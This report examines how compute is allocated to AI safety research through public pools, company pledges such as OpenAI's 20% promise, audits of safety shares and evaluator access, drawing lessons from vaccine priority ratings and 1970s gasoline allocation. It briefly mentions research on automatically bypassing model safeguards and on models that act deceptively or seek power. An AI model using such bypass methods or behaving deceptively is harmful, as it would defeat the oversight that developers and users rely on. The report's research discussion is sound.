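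Safety seems to have lost its special position because NAIRR, which was always meant to serve many sciences, had begun with a narrow theme. The change of president is a less likely reason. The pilot did grow out of President Biden's executive order on AI, according to the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects*, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, eight months after safety had lost its position. A safety lab that relies on a general pool should expect the theme to change.

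NAIRR still supports safety work. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes research on the vulnerabilities of AI tools and a project at Northeastern University that lets researchers examine the internal computations of large models. The Northeastern project matters more than its size suggests because many other groups can use it for interpretability research.

Britain, by contrast, guarantees time on AIRR to the government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models. The institute decides for itself how to use the time. DSIT justifies the guarantee by AISI's need to work independently and at scale, but its roadmap doesn't specify a number of hours. Outside researchers can use this time only if AISI lets them. The priorities of the open access call are AI for scientific discovery, biology, fusion, materials, medicine and quantum technology. Researchers applying to study deception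 in models would have to present their project as a new algorithm or software tool for science.

Such a project could still use the entry-level route, which offers up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months, according to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. Some safety groups have obtained computing time, through this route or another. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* mentions "frontier AI safety" among about 1,000 projects in Isambard-AI's first year.

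The pools' overall totals don't list safety separately, so its share is hard to estimate. The best evidence comes from cash grants. FAS's *Trust Issues* sampled NSF computing grants from 2018 to 2022 and found that roughly 10–15% of AI funding went to trustworthy AI, a category that includes privacy and fairness. If NAIRR's 800 projects divided the same way, 80 to 120 would be in that category. Fewer would meet this report's narrower definition, since robustness, the largest part of the category, received only about 6% of AI funding.

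### Pools for safety research alone

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, has run the best-known dedicated pool of computing power for safety research. Its *CAIS Compute Cluster* describes 80 Nvidia A100 GPUs that are free to use, with staff to help. More than 150 researchers actively use the cluster, which has supported about 100 papers. One showed how to bypass the safeguards of GPT-4 and other models automatically, and others tested whether models behave deceptively or seek power.

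That is a good result for a small machine. Running constantly, its 80 A100 accelerators provide about 700,000 hours a year. A single project could request twice that in the UK's open call, on much newer and faster chips. But the centre no longer accepts new applications from outside, so a safety lab founded this year can't use the pool that would seem to suit it best.

Under AISI's *The Alignment Project*, researchers typically receive £50,000 to £1 million along with computing time from Amazon's cloud division, which has committed up to £5 million of credits. The full £5 million would buy about a million H200-hours at November rental prices. AISI says researchers may also get credits for using finished models. Amazon's contribution is small compared with AIRR, but alignment researchers don't have to compete with fusion or drug discovery projects for it.

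Joining compute to a grant also pays the person who writes the code, which a free allocation doesn't do. UKRI's open call comes with no funding, and companies and other non-academic applicants have to cover part of the project's costs themselves. For a feasibility study by a small organisation, the donated compute can make up at most 70% of eligible costs. Only recognised research organisations can apply to do fundamental research, so a small safety non-profit without that status could be turned away for a study that a university could submit unchanged.

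### The COVID-19 consortium and the reserve that didn't follow

Public pools can move much faster in an emergency. In March 2020 the US government, IBM and a group of laboratories, universities and technology companies set up the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium in about a week. Members volunteered time on their machines, and researchers applied through a single website. Scientists judged each short proposal on its merits, and a second group then matched it to a machine, much as NAIRR does now. Decisions usually took days. By the end of 2020 the consortium had 43 members, had received more than 175 proposals from over 15 countries and had supported about 100 projects.

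A safety scheme couldn't rely on several of the conditions that made this possible. The owners of the machines wanted to help and had no stake in what the research found. In an AI emergency, some of the most useful machines would belong to companies whose own models were under suspicion. Reviewers in 2020 also had little trouble deciding what qualified. Simulating the virus's spike protein was plainly COVID research, and nobody could plausibly have described building a chatbot that way.

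In 2021 federal agencies published a blueprint for a National Strategic Computing Reserve, which would have kept a similar coalition ready between crises. Computer owners would have signed agreements in advance, and a small office would have maintained the procedures and called on members when needed. The reserve seems never to have been set up. In the next emergency, organizers would probably have to phone computer owners again, although NAIRR now has much of what is needed to review proposals and match them to computers.

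The British government can act more directly because it controls the machines. UKRI reserves the right to pause any project in its open call to free AIRR for high-priority projects or urgent national needs. It promises to give as much notice as it can and to help reschedule the work. DSIT mentions public health threats and security scenarios as possible reasons for a pause. An urgent test of a dangerous model could well qualify, even though routine safety research has no priority there.

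### What counts as safety research

A pool can define safety by topic, as NAIRR's first call did. Its list included testing AI systems, making models more interpretable, protecting them against attack and ensuring they follow society's values. It also included improving "accuracy, validity, and reliability of model performance, while controlling bias", so a company training a better medical chatbot could truthfully have applied under that heading.

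Specialists also have trouble with the boundary. The Center for AI Safety's list of supported research includes WebArena, a set of realistic tasks for testing how well AI agents can use websites. Such a test can help developers build more capable agents and help evaluators see what agents might do unsupervised. The list also includes a paper on improving the numerical representations of text that language models produce, which looks like capabilities research, and one on detecting malware on Android phones, which looks like ordinary computer security. The centre may have had good reasons to support all three, but another reviewer could have rejected them under the same definition.

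Asking what a project would change is more promising than asking about intentions, since almost every applicant will sincerely say that they want AI to go well. *Safetywashing*, a paper co-written by researchers at the Center for AI Safety, found that scores on a well-known test of truthfulness mostly tracked a model's general ability, while scores on a test of unethical and power-seeking behaviour in text games did not.

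Reviewers could allow for the overlap between safety and general ability by comparing a result with what a generally stronger model would have achieved anyway. Suppose that across existing models, each extra point of general ability goes with 0.8 points on a truthfulness test. One lab's method raises ability by five points and truthfulness by six. The extra ability predicts four of those six points, leaving two. Another lab's method raises truthfulness by only three points but leaves ability unchanged, so it has done more for safety despite the smaller total gain.

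Applicants could game this measure too. Random scores don't track general ability either, so a lab could pick a noisy benchmark and claim that its work was pure safety research. The comparison also can't assess work without a benchmark, such as a mathematical theory of when oversight fails. And some safety properties that improve with ability are still worth studying, if only to find out when the improvement stops.

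Excluding particular activities is easier than defining the whole field. A safety pool could exclude training general-purpose models above a certain size and tuning products that the applicant sells. It could accept evaluations, attacks on safeguards, tests of monitoring and studies of existing models' internals. These rules would let in some work of doubtful value and exclude a few good projects, such as training a large model from scratch to watch deceptive behaviour emerge, so the pool would need a way to grant exceptions. But an auditor could check compliance with most of the rules from a project's code and job records, whereas nobody could check a definition based on good intentions that way.

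"Public interest" is an even looser term. UKRI's earlier route particularly welcomed projects that served the government's five missions, but the first of these was growing the economy, which nearly any commercial project could claim to do. NAIRR's requirement to publish is more useful here, because a company gains less from free compute if its competitors can read the results. The British rule that companies must pay part of the cost also discourages frivolous applications, but it may deter companies with little money too.

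Relabelling is harder to prevent once the award has begun. A team might win 100,000 hours for testing a model's safeguards and spend half of them making the model better at programming. Scheduler records wouldn't show the change, but the pool's operators could ask for the training code, or release the second half of the hours only after a short demonstration. The UK already releases hours in stages and could add such a check between them, though the stages currently serve a technical purpose.

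### Reviewers with a stake in the result

The people best able to judge a safety proposal often work with the applicant or compete with them. Canada asks scientific reviewers to sign a confidentiality agreement and accept a conflict-of-interest policy. Its ten review committees cover fields from astronomy to the humanities, but none is dedicated to AI safety, so a safety proposal would presumably go to the computer science and mathematics committee. Reviewers there are less likely to be close rivals of the applicant but may also know less about the subject.

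UKRI's open call makes applicants review one another's proposals. Each applicant receives up to five proposals, has three or four weeks to review them, and may not use AI tools. UKRI rejects the application of anyone who fails to send reviews on time. Under the *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance*, it also rejects the application of any reviewer who consistently gives poor or unsupported scores. UKRI divides applicants into pools so that nobody's scores can affect the ranking of their own proposal.

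This removes the most obvious reason to mark down a competitor, but a researcher might still want to hold back a rival group that will compete for papers and staff next year. The method also sends proposals to reviewers from other fields, as the guidance warns. A fusion expert might spot a bad estimate of GPU-hours in a proposal to study model deception but be unable to tell whether the research question is new.

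NAIRR has a conflict of interest that matters particularly for safety research. OpenAI and Anthropic supply model services to it, and every supplier has a representative on the matching committee. Applicants can ask to hide a proposal from private partners only if they request nothing but government-funded machines. An evaluator who wants to test one of those companies' models needs the company's own resources, so the company may learn how the evaluator plans to test its model before deciding whether to help.

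Even a small dedicated pool has this problem. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, is an author of many of the papers on the center's list. A charity can properly use its own cluster, but an outside lab with different priorities would want somebody else to make the decision. AISI separates the roles a little more. By its own account, more than 150 outside reviewers shortlisted 82 applications for one of its grant programmes, an expert panel assessed them, and AISI chose the final 20.

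### Review, lottery or equal shares

Expert review is slow and sometimes biased, so some pools leave part of the decision to chance. In its open call, UKRI sorts reviewed proposals into three tiers, the lowest of which gets no computing time. It allocates time to the top tier first, with some randomisation if there isn't enough for every proposal, and then draws from the middle tier until the hours run out.

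A simple calculation shows why this can be sensible. Suppose the true quality of proposals follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a star on UKRI's five-star scale. Five reviewers score each proposal, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of three-quarters of a star. If one proposal's total score is one star higher than another's, it is the better proposal only about 64% of the time.

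Reviewers are much more useful for comparing applications across the whole field. On the same assumptions, funding the top 30% by score selects projects that are on average 0.48 stars better than those chosen by a lottery among all applicants. Funding the top 15% outright and half of the next 30% by lottery reduces that advantage to about 0.44 stars, a loss of about a tenth. With partial randomisation, officials don't have to argue over proposals they can't tell apart, and knowing a reviewer doesn't improve an applicant's chances in the middle-tier lottery.

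If reviewers share the same blind spots, the case for a lottery is stronger in safety research than these figures suggest. When five experts all favour one approach to alignment, their errors aren't independent, and averaging their scores won't correct the bias. A lottery gives an unfashionable idea a chance. It also gives a chance to a capabilities project whose applicants describe it as safety research, which is a reason to check eligibility before the draw.

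A lottery also favours organisations that submit more applications, and UKRI sets no limit on the number from one organisation. If each proposal in the middle tier has a one-in-four chance, a group with ten proposals has a 94% chance of at least one award, compared with 25% for a group with one. The obligation to write reviews adds some work for each extra application, but a cap on applications would limit them more reliably.

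Equal shares avoid both judging applicants and leaving the outcome to chance. Britain has set aside six million GPU-hours over three years for a cohort of AI fellows. According to UKRI's *Turing AI Pioneer Interdisciplinary Fellowships EOI for AI Research Resource*, each fellow starts with 500,000 hours, and time that one doesn't need can go to another. This works because a selection panel has already chosen the fellows. If a safety pool promised equal shares to anyone who asked, people would relabel their work as safety research to qualify, and each share would shrink.

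Equal shares can also be too small to use. If Canada had divided its 2025 GPU awards equally among all 702 applicants, each would have received about 19 units, equivalent to fewer than two H100s for a year and below the Alliance's minimum request of 25 units. Some applicants wanted only ordinary processors, so the share for those who wanted GPUs would have been a bit higher. DSIT rejects equal division on these grounds. It describes its principle for AIRR as "Inclusivity, but not equality" and prefers large projects to many small ones.

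For small amounts, though, elaborate review is hard to justify. Five reviewers spending three hours each on a proposal use 15 hours of skilled work. That is a lot for a 10,000-hour award, worth about $65,000 at H200 rental prices, but very little for one of 1.4 million hours, worth about $9 million. A safety pool could reasonably give a small fixed amount to any group that passes a check of its identity and topic, then ask for evidence from that award before considering a larger one. Expert reviewers would then have time for the big requests, where a mistake could use up a fifth of the year's supply.

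## Reserved shares for safety inside AI companies

Public pools of computing time are small compared with what AI companies use. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. One per cent of that would rent about 15 million H200-hours at November prices, nearly twice what Britain offered in its latest open call. If a large company kept a promise to reserve a share of its compute for safety research, that share could therefore do more for the research than any public pool.

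### Competing with products for machines

An AI company uses compute to train new models, run research experiments, serve customers and do safety work. Its executives decide how much each team gets. According to Kahn (2024), *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, OpenAI's executives reviewed these budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between reviews.

Safety teams are at a disadvantage in such reviews. A product team can show how much revenue its computing brings in, and a capabilities team can point to the next model the company will sell. A safety team mostly offers a lower chance of harm, and much of that harm would fall on people outside the company. To get 1,000 accelerators for three months, it has to persuade executives to give up computing time that would rent for about $14 million. A quarterly budget also makes it risky to start a project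 that needs a year of steady access.

### OpenAI's 20 per cent

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment*, it promised "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" for the problem. The phrase "to date" limited the promise to a share of the compute OpenAI had in 2023, so the amount would not grow if the company acquired more.

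The team never learned how OpenAI would calculate the amount. One of Kahn's sources said the promise could have meant 20% every year, 5% every year, or very little until the fourth year. If OpenAI had secured 100 units a year in 2023 and its compute then tripled annually, as Josh You finds its compute spending has, it would have 100, 300, 900 and 2,700 units in the four years, or 4,000 in total. Twenty units a year would add up to 80, or 2% of that total, and five a year to 20, or 0.5%. Anyone who took the promise to mean a fifth of OpenAI's compute would have expected 800 units.

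By either calculation, the team seems to have received less than OpenAI promised. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Kahn that the team never came close to receiving the promised amount and that executives routinely rejected its requests for flex compute. OpenAI did not respond to his questions. According to Tech Brew, a later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at about 1–2%, on the company's oldest hardware. That falls short of the promise even on the 5% reading, unless OpenAI meant to deliver most of the compute at the end.

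Five of Kahn's sources said the team had more trouble getting compute after November 2023, when its co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, voted to fire chief executive Sam Altman, who then returned. But another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence to get it compute, and he played no part in directing it after that November.

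Sutskever and the other co-leader, Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its wider research arm. Safety researchers may well learn more by working beside the people who train the models, but the change also left nobody responsible for claiming the 20%.

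That summer, US senators asked in a letter (2024) whether OpenAI would honour the promise. OpenAI replied that it would, NDTV reported, and that the promise "was always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company". The original announcement partly supports this, since OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI also promised the compute specifically for superintelligence alignment, and described the new team's work as additional to its existing work on the safety of models like ChatGPT. Under the later reading, OpenAI could also count the compute used for that existing work. Altman's post at the time mentioned "at least 20% of the computing resources" but left out the 2023 baseline, which made the promise sound much larger than it was.

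The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still keep the promise as written. In the example, 20 units would take less than 1% of its compute in the final year. OpenAI does not appear to have published how much compute it has delivered so far.

### What companies disclose now

The most specific published figure comes from Anthropic, which estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). If most of the compute spending that doesn't serve paying customers goes to research, safety's share is around $400 million a quarter. This is a rough guess, because that week may not be typical and Anthropic itself decided what counted as safety work.

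Anthropic also warned that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so the percentage doesn't measure its overall safety effort (IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026)). This is fair, since a team of 50 people studying a model's internal activity may use less compute in a year than one training run uses in a day. But a company could use the same argument to excuse almost any figure, so one that relied on it would need to publish staff numbers or spending as well.

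In August 2026, OpenAI said that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its compute costs, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. If a company applied such monitoring to everything it ran, it would use 20 units of compute on monitoring for every 100 units of ordinary work, or about 17% of the total. The company could then report that 17% as its safety share without doing any safety research. Monitoring may well prevent harm, but mostly from the current model, whereas safety research is supposed to help with later ones.

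Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a comparable percentage. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes outside estimates of how much compute Google DeepMind and four other developers use for research and for running models. These estimates help establish the total, but outsiders can't easily tell which research jobs are safety work. Publications are another rough guide. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* finds that safety's share of Anthropic's published research has fallen markedly, but adds that capabilities researchers may simply have started publishing more.

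### Proposals for a required share

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. Those budgets cover salaries as well as compute, so a company could meet the target by employing many researchers and giving them relatively little compute.

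More recent proposals deal with compute directly. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project would set minimum shares of compute for customers and for transparent safety research, and a monthly ceiling on risk. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe how to verify a limit on capabilities research. In their illustration, capabilities research falls from 66% to 20% of a company's compute, and customers get 51%.

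Their sample figures for a company without a limit also show how much percentages depend on the denominator. Of every 100 units of compute, 64 go to capabilities research, four to other research, 21 to customers and four to misuse filters, and seven sit idle. Two of the customers' units produce training data, so the illustration counts 66 for capabilities. Suppose the four units of other research are all safety research, and the company added 40 of its 100 units this year.

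| Denominator | Units | Safety research only | Safety research and misuse filters | Units needed for a one-third share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All compute | 100 | 4% | 8% | 33 |
| Research compute | 68 | 6% | 12% | 23 |
| Capacity added this year | 40 | 10% | 20% | 13 |

The company could report anything from 4% to 20% without changing any of the jobs it runs. If it also reclassified ten units of ordinary product testing (such as checks that a coding assistant doesn't crash) from capabilities to safety, safety would rise from 6% to 21% of research compute.

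Reserving one-third of research compute for safety would raise the safety team's allocation from four units to 23 and cut the capabilities team's from 64 to 45. If the company's compute grew fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending has, and each team kept its new share, capabilities research would be back at 64 units in about three months. A required share can therefore support a great deal of safety work, but it is a weak way to slow AI development.

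### Checking the numbers

Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process", as Wheatley reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026). An auditor can check how much compute a company used by comparing its logs with its chips, electricity use and cloud bills, but it is much harder to check what a job was for.

Dean and Larsen would have each company log every job with its owner, chip type, running time, code and data, and convert the hours into a common unit. AI systems and people would then sort the jobs into capabilities and other work. Every two weeks or so, the company would publish the totals, its likely error rate and descriptions of perhaps 30 projects outside capabilities, chosen at random and weighted by compute. An outside auditor would verify the disclosure. Dean and Larsen suggest putting the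 disclosure first in the safety framework that large developers publish under California's SB 53, and later in financial disclosures or another channel with real penalties for lying.

Random sampling is a good defence against large-scale relabelling. If a tenth of the compute reported as safety research really went to product testing, a sample of 30 projects would include at least one relabelled project 96% of the time. If the figure were 2%, the chance would be only 45%. The auditor would also have to recognise the relabelled project from the company's own description.

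Dean and Larsen think their basic method would be unreliable if companies had strong reasons to cheat. A company could, for example, run capabilities research on someone else's machines or disguise it as other work. They expect stronger auditing to limit the error to about 6%. If that means six units in every 100, an auditor could check whether capabilities research had fallen from 66 units to 20. The auditor could not confirm that the example's four-unit safety budget existed, however, because the error is larger than the whole budget.

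A cap on capabilities work and a minimum share for safety also need different definitions. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count harmless work as capabilities than let useful capabilities work escape a limit. They would allow some narrow product development outside the limit, along with narrow safety work. That does little harm under a cap, since testing a customer-service chatbot doesn't produce a stronger model. But under a minimum share for safety, this product development would be the easiest work to relabel as safety. A safety minimum therefore needs its own list of activities, narrower than "everything except capabilities".

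### Compute for outside evaluators

A required share of compute would help outside evaluators only if some of it went to them. Anthropic says the independent organisations that have tested its models include the UK's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the non-profit METR. How much such groups can learn depends partly on how long they have to test a model and how heavily they can use it.

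OpenAI gave METR three weeks with early versions of its o3 and o4-mini models before their release in April 2025, according to their system card. The hacking evaluation described earlier, with 500 attempts of three hours each, needs 1,500 hours of running time. An account limited to one attempt at a time would finish 168 attempts in three weeks, while one that can run ten at once would finish all 500 in just over six days. Raising the usage cap can therefore help as much as an earlier start.

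The size of a credit grant can also limit an evaluation. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has offered outside researchers up to $1,000 for model usage. If one attempt costs $20, that pays for 50. A model that succeeds once in every 100 attempts would fail all 50 about 60% of the time, and an evaluator might wrongly conclude that it lacked the ability. With 500 attempts, the chance of missing it would be under 1%, but the test would cost $10,000, which is trivial for the company but not for a small non-profit.

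Evaluators need access to the company as well as the model to answer some questions. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR used internal evidence to judge how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions, and say which findings relied on redacted material. Those rights are valuable, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

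Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to go further and embed evaluators from several organisations. They would have access to processes, systems and data comparable to what its internal risk assessment teams have. They would monitor figures such as the safety share, and could check the 6% against the logs. To repeat the company's experiments or run new ones, they would also need a compute budget that Anthropic's managers couldn't cut at a quarterly review.

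## What priority costs those who are moved back

A compute budget that managers can't cut protects an evaluator by making someone else wait. The delay may be the only harm, but priority can also move goods to less valuable uses, make people spend time on queues and applications, keep officials busy, and give suppliers less reason to expand. Most of the evidence on these harms comes from the pandemic, when American agencies put vaccine orders first, and from the gasoline shortages of the 1970s.

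### The patients behind the vaccine orders

In December 2020 the US government used the Defense Production Act to give COVID-19 vaccines priority at Catalent, a company that makes and bottles drugs for other firms. Catalent cancelled production slots it had guaranteed to Horizon Therapeutics for Tepezza. Tepezza was the only drug American regulators had approved for thyroid eye disease, which causes bulging eyes and double vision and can threaten sight. Horizon Therapeutics (2020) announced the coming shortage on 17 December, and S&P Global reported that the capacity had gone to Moderna's vaccine.

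About 2,000 patients who were on the drug in the third quarter of 2020 may have gone without it for more than four months, according to CIDRAP's *Eye disease drug to resupply after COVID-related disruption*. One patient, Vicki Grant, had received six of her eight doses. The doses had worked well, but by the end of March her vision was blurring again and she had stopped driving on freeways. Horizon Therapeutics also postponed two clinical trials of the drug, one of them for a different disease.

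Supply returned in April 2021. On 30 March regulators had allowed Horizon to make more vials in each production slot, according to Eyewire News' *Horizon Therapeutics to resupply market with Tepezza*. The recovery therefore seems to have come from higher output per slot rather than from a reduction in vaccine work.

Terry Smith, one of the drug's developers, told CIDRAP that the government's decision was understandable. It was probably a good trade, given how many people the vaccine protected, but it placed a heavy burden on a small group of patients who had no obvious way to appeal. Grant's efforts included emailing people at the Food and Drug Administration.

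Some drug shortages in those months may have had little to do with ratings. Pfizer warned hospitals that increased vaccine production might leave them short of several drugs, including an antibiotic, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Invoking Defense Production Act for COVID-19 vaccines causing shortages of some drugs*. Pfizer was making its own vaccine, and a company can put its most urgent product first without being ordered to.

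### What auditors could count

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *COVID-19* (2021) counts 73 priority ratings on pandemic contracts and orders between March 2020 and September 2021. Of these, 25 were for medical supplies such as respirators and ventilators, 37 for vaccines, treatments and related supplies, and 11 for diagnostics.

That number is tiny compared with the ordinary use of the Act. Russell (2025), in *Defense Production Act*, testimony on GAO's later work, reports over 2.5 million ratings for fiscal years 2018 to 2024, nearly all of them for military goods and services. The Defense Department's share is a rough estimate based on the number of main contracts it signed. The number of ratings is a poor guide to harm, because one order at Catalent interrupted treatment for about 2,000 people, while thousands of orders for aircraft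 parts may delay nobody.

Agencies had trouble tracking the pandemic ratings because the federal contract database had no field for them. In July 2021, the White House budget office set up a page to collect them, but agencies had already placed 69 of the 73 ratings by then. Even a complete list would show only who went first. To measure displacement, officials would also need to know whose orders moved back and for how long.

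The health department eventually wrote a template for staff to assess how a proposed rating might affect other contracts and suppliers. Agencies also began meeting to discuss such effects, including whether rating liquid oxygen for hospitals would leave too little for water treatment plants. A compute scheme could do better with fairly little effort, because a provider could use its scheduler records to publish how many accelerator-hours rated work took from other customers and the average delay those customers faced.

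### Gasoline by historical share

Arab oil producers stopped shipments to the United States in October 1973, and Congress responded by ordering the government to allocate oil and its products. Prices were already controlled. The basic rule allocated supply in proportion to what buyers had bought in 1972, so if supply fell to 90% of the 1972 level, each buyer would get 90% of its 1972 volume (Albrecht, Tabarrok and Whitmeyer 2026, *Chaos and Misallocation under Price Controls*). Officials then made many exceptions, including for defence, farming, essential services and independent refiners.

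A similar rule applied during the 1979 gasoline shortage. Suppliers had to keep selling to their historical customers and generally had to apply the same allocation fraction nationwide, according to GAO's *Gasoline Allocation* (1980). They also had to set aside 5% for states to distribute in hardship cases.

Suppose a supplier sold 100 gallons in the historical month, ten to farmers and 90 to service stations, and now has 92. It sets aside 4.6 for the state. The farmers come first and now want 12, so the stations get 75.4, or 84% of their old volume. An 8% shortfall becomes a 16% cut for the stations, not counting anything the state gives back to them. Verleger (1979), in *The U.S. Petroleum Crisis of 1979*, found cuts of about this size, with stations getting 80–90% of their 1978 volumes. Their supply fell by more than the total gasoline supply because priority customers' needs had grown.

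Allocating fuel by historical shares also left it in the wrong places. In February 1974 the national shortfall was about 9%. More than 90% of surveyed stations in Connecticut and Massachusetts had run out or were limiting purchases, while stations in Idaho, Montana, Utah, Hawaii and Wyoming reported no problems.

Albrecht and colleagues estimate that losing 9% of supply would have cost about 2% of what drivers had spent on gasoline before the crisis, even if the remaining gasoline had gone to the drivers who valued it most. They then add the cost of poor distribution. In their calibration, the 62% of stations operating normally sold about 6% more than before the crisis, and the rest sold about a third less. Moving a gallon from a normally operating station to one of the others would have gained the difference between what the two sets of drivers were willing to pay.

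Nobody observed demand at such low volumes, so Albrecht and colleagues calculate a range. They estimate that poor distribution cost between 2.2% and 17.5% of pre-crisis spending, or roughly one to nine times as much as the shortage itself. The survey recorded only whether a station was open, limiting sales or out of fuel, so they had to assume how much each group of stations sold.

They mainly blame price controls. If a gallon earns the same everywhere, a tiny difference in delivery cost can decide where all the fuel goes. But the law also tied suppliers to their old customers, which kept them from freely choosing the cheapest route, and the survey can't separate the two explanations. Either way, a compute reserve would cause much less of this loss if rents on the remaining machines could move freely.

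The government had powers to correct the pattern but used them badly. The Department of Energy's *Draft Regulatory Analysis Notice of Proposed Rulemaking Motor Gasoline Allocation Revisions* (1980) reports that in the summer of 1979 surplus gasoline stayed in rural areas while drivers queued in cities. GAO's *Effects in Washington, D.C., Area of 1979 Gasoline Shortage* (1980) found that the capital got less than its proportionate share. Neither the department nor the oil companies used their authority to send it more. Despite the shortage, the capital's average price that July was below the national average, so suppliers had no reason to send more on their own.

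Helping small firms could also misdirect supplies. In April 1979 the department began ordering the 15 largest refiners to sell crude oil to smaller ones, and they sold about 23 million barrels this way in the second quarter. Some buyers had no equipment for making gasoline. Verleger estimates that the transfers reduced gasoline supply by 50,000 to 100,000 barrels a day, a tenth to a fifth of the total fall from the year before. A compute office could repeat this mistake by giving a large cluster to a lab with no engineers who can run it.

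### Time spent in line

When price controls kept gasoline prices from rising, drivers waited in line, and Robert Deacon and Jon Sonstelie found a way to measure what that time was worth to them. *Market behavior under partial price controls* describes how the controls differed from firm to firm in 1979 and 1980. Neighbouring stations could therefore charge different prices, and a driver could wait for cheap gasoline or pay more and leave at once. If ten gallons cost $1 less at a station with a 15-minute line, a driver who joins the line values an hour at $4 or less, and one who drives past it values an hour at $4 or more. Deacon and Sonstelie studied the choices of 170 drivers and, according to *Value of time* (Wolff, 2014), estimated that people valued waiting time at about 78% of their gross wage. Some of that may reflect a dislike of queues rather than lost earnings.

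Deacon and Sonstelie (1989), in *The Welfare Costs of Rationing by Waiting*, compared these costs with what the controls saved drivers. Besides waiting, drivers bought more fuel on each visit so that they could come back less often, which was also wasteful. For every $100 that the controls transferred from sellers to drivers, drivers as a group lost an estimated $116 worth of time and trouble.

Frech and Lee (1987), in *The Welfare Cost of Rationing-By-Queuing Across Markets*, studied a different loss, caused by unequal lines. They compared urban and rural markets in California in both crises, counting the full price of a gallon as the money paid plus the value of the wait. If waiting adds 30 cents a gallon in the city and 10 cents in the country, moving a gallon to the city gains 20 cents. City drivers did face longer lines, so the state could have gained from moving fuel to the cities even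 with the same total shortage.

These figures would be far too high for a scheduler queue, because a researcher can do something else while a job waits. Applying for compute is more like waiting in a gasoline line, because it takes up the applicant's time. If seven groups each spend $10,000 of staff time applying for a 10,000-hour award worth roughly $65,000, together they spend more than the award is worth.

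### Staff, forms and exceptions

GAO's report on gasoline allocation describes "a chaotic program" with poor management, too few staff, bad data and many possible violations. The states were unprepared when they suddenly had to hand out their 5%. A Senate subcommittee concluded that the programme failed in 1979 and might have lengthened the gasoline lines (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Department of Energy gasoline-allocation program*). GAO still wanted to fix the programme, partly because the government had no other way to manage supplies in a shortfall of under 20%.

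Exceptions added to the work and gave companies more to dispute. In 1979, a company could get a bigger share of gasoline if its average monthly purchases between October and February had been at least 10% above those in a month of the historical period. The Department of Energy admitted that this test often measured seasonal demand rather than growth. A station near a ski resort, for example, might have qualified because winter was its busy time. The department also considered letting more existing stations apply for extra gasoline, but estimated that handling the applications might take 25% more regional staff.

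The rules also outlasted the shortage. Frank Zarb, who ran the Federal Energy Administration, told senators that the rules had worked well in the first half of 1974. But by May 1975 oil was plentiful and the rules were still in force. Zarb cited a trade group of independent fuel companies, which the law was meant to protect, complaining that they were being "strangled by red tape" (Zarb 1975, *Statement of Frank G. Zarb*). A compute scheme created this winter could also outlive its purpose if rents keep falling.

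### Why suppliers held back

Some rules made it profitable to sell less. In 1979 refiners could raise gasoline prices each month to cover the previous month's increase in crude costs, even on gasoline they had already made. If crude went up by two cents a gallon in April, a refiner that held its gasoline until May could charge two cents more for it. Crude costs rose by at least that much in each of April, May and June, while Verleger calculates that holding a gallon for a month cost about half a cent.

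Refiners that produced more than the year before also had to report a surplus, and officials could order them to sell it to a competitor's stations, which weakened their reason to expand.

Economists who discussed Verleger's paper doubted that the rules explained most of the stockpiling. They pointed out that stocks were low and future supplies uncertain, so companies would have built up stocks anyway. Arthur Okun thought the stockpiling was prudent. But most of the economists agreed that the allocation system had made the gasoline shortage worse.

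The effect on long-term investment is also hard to isolate. Zarb said refiners postponed new capacity after President Nixon froze prices in August 1971. They announced plans for two million barrels a day within two months of the removal of oil import quotas in April 1973. Price controls had also loosened by then, but taxes, import policy and uncertain environmental rules had discouraged building too. His account is better evidence that refiners disliked uncertainty than that price controls alone stopped them from investing.

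### Where precedence worked

Most of the companies that spoke to GAO about pandemic ratings said they had received supplies faster. One used a rated order to get meltblown fabric, a scarce material for N95 respirators, which let it meet its own delivery date. Vaccine makers said ratings kept their supplies steady. But GAO chose companies that were making vaccines or carrying out rated contracts and government-backed expansions, so its sample mostly missed firms in Horizon's position. One vaccine maker did warn that ratings could reduce supplies of other medicines, such as seasonal flu vaccine.

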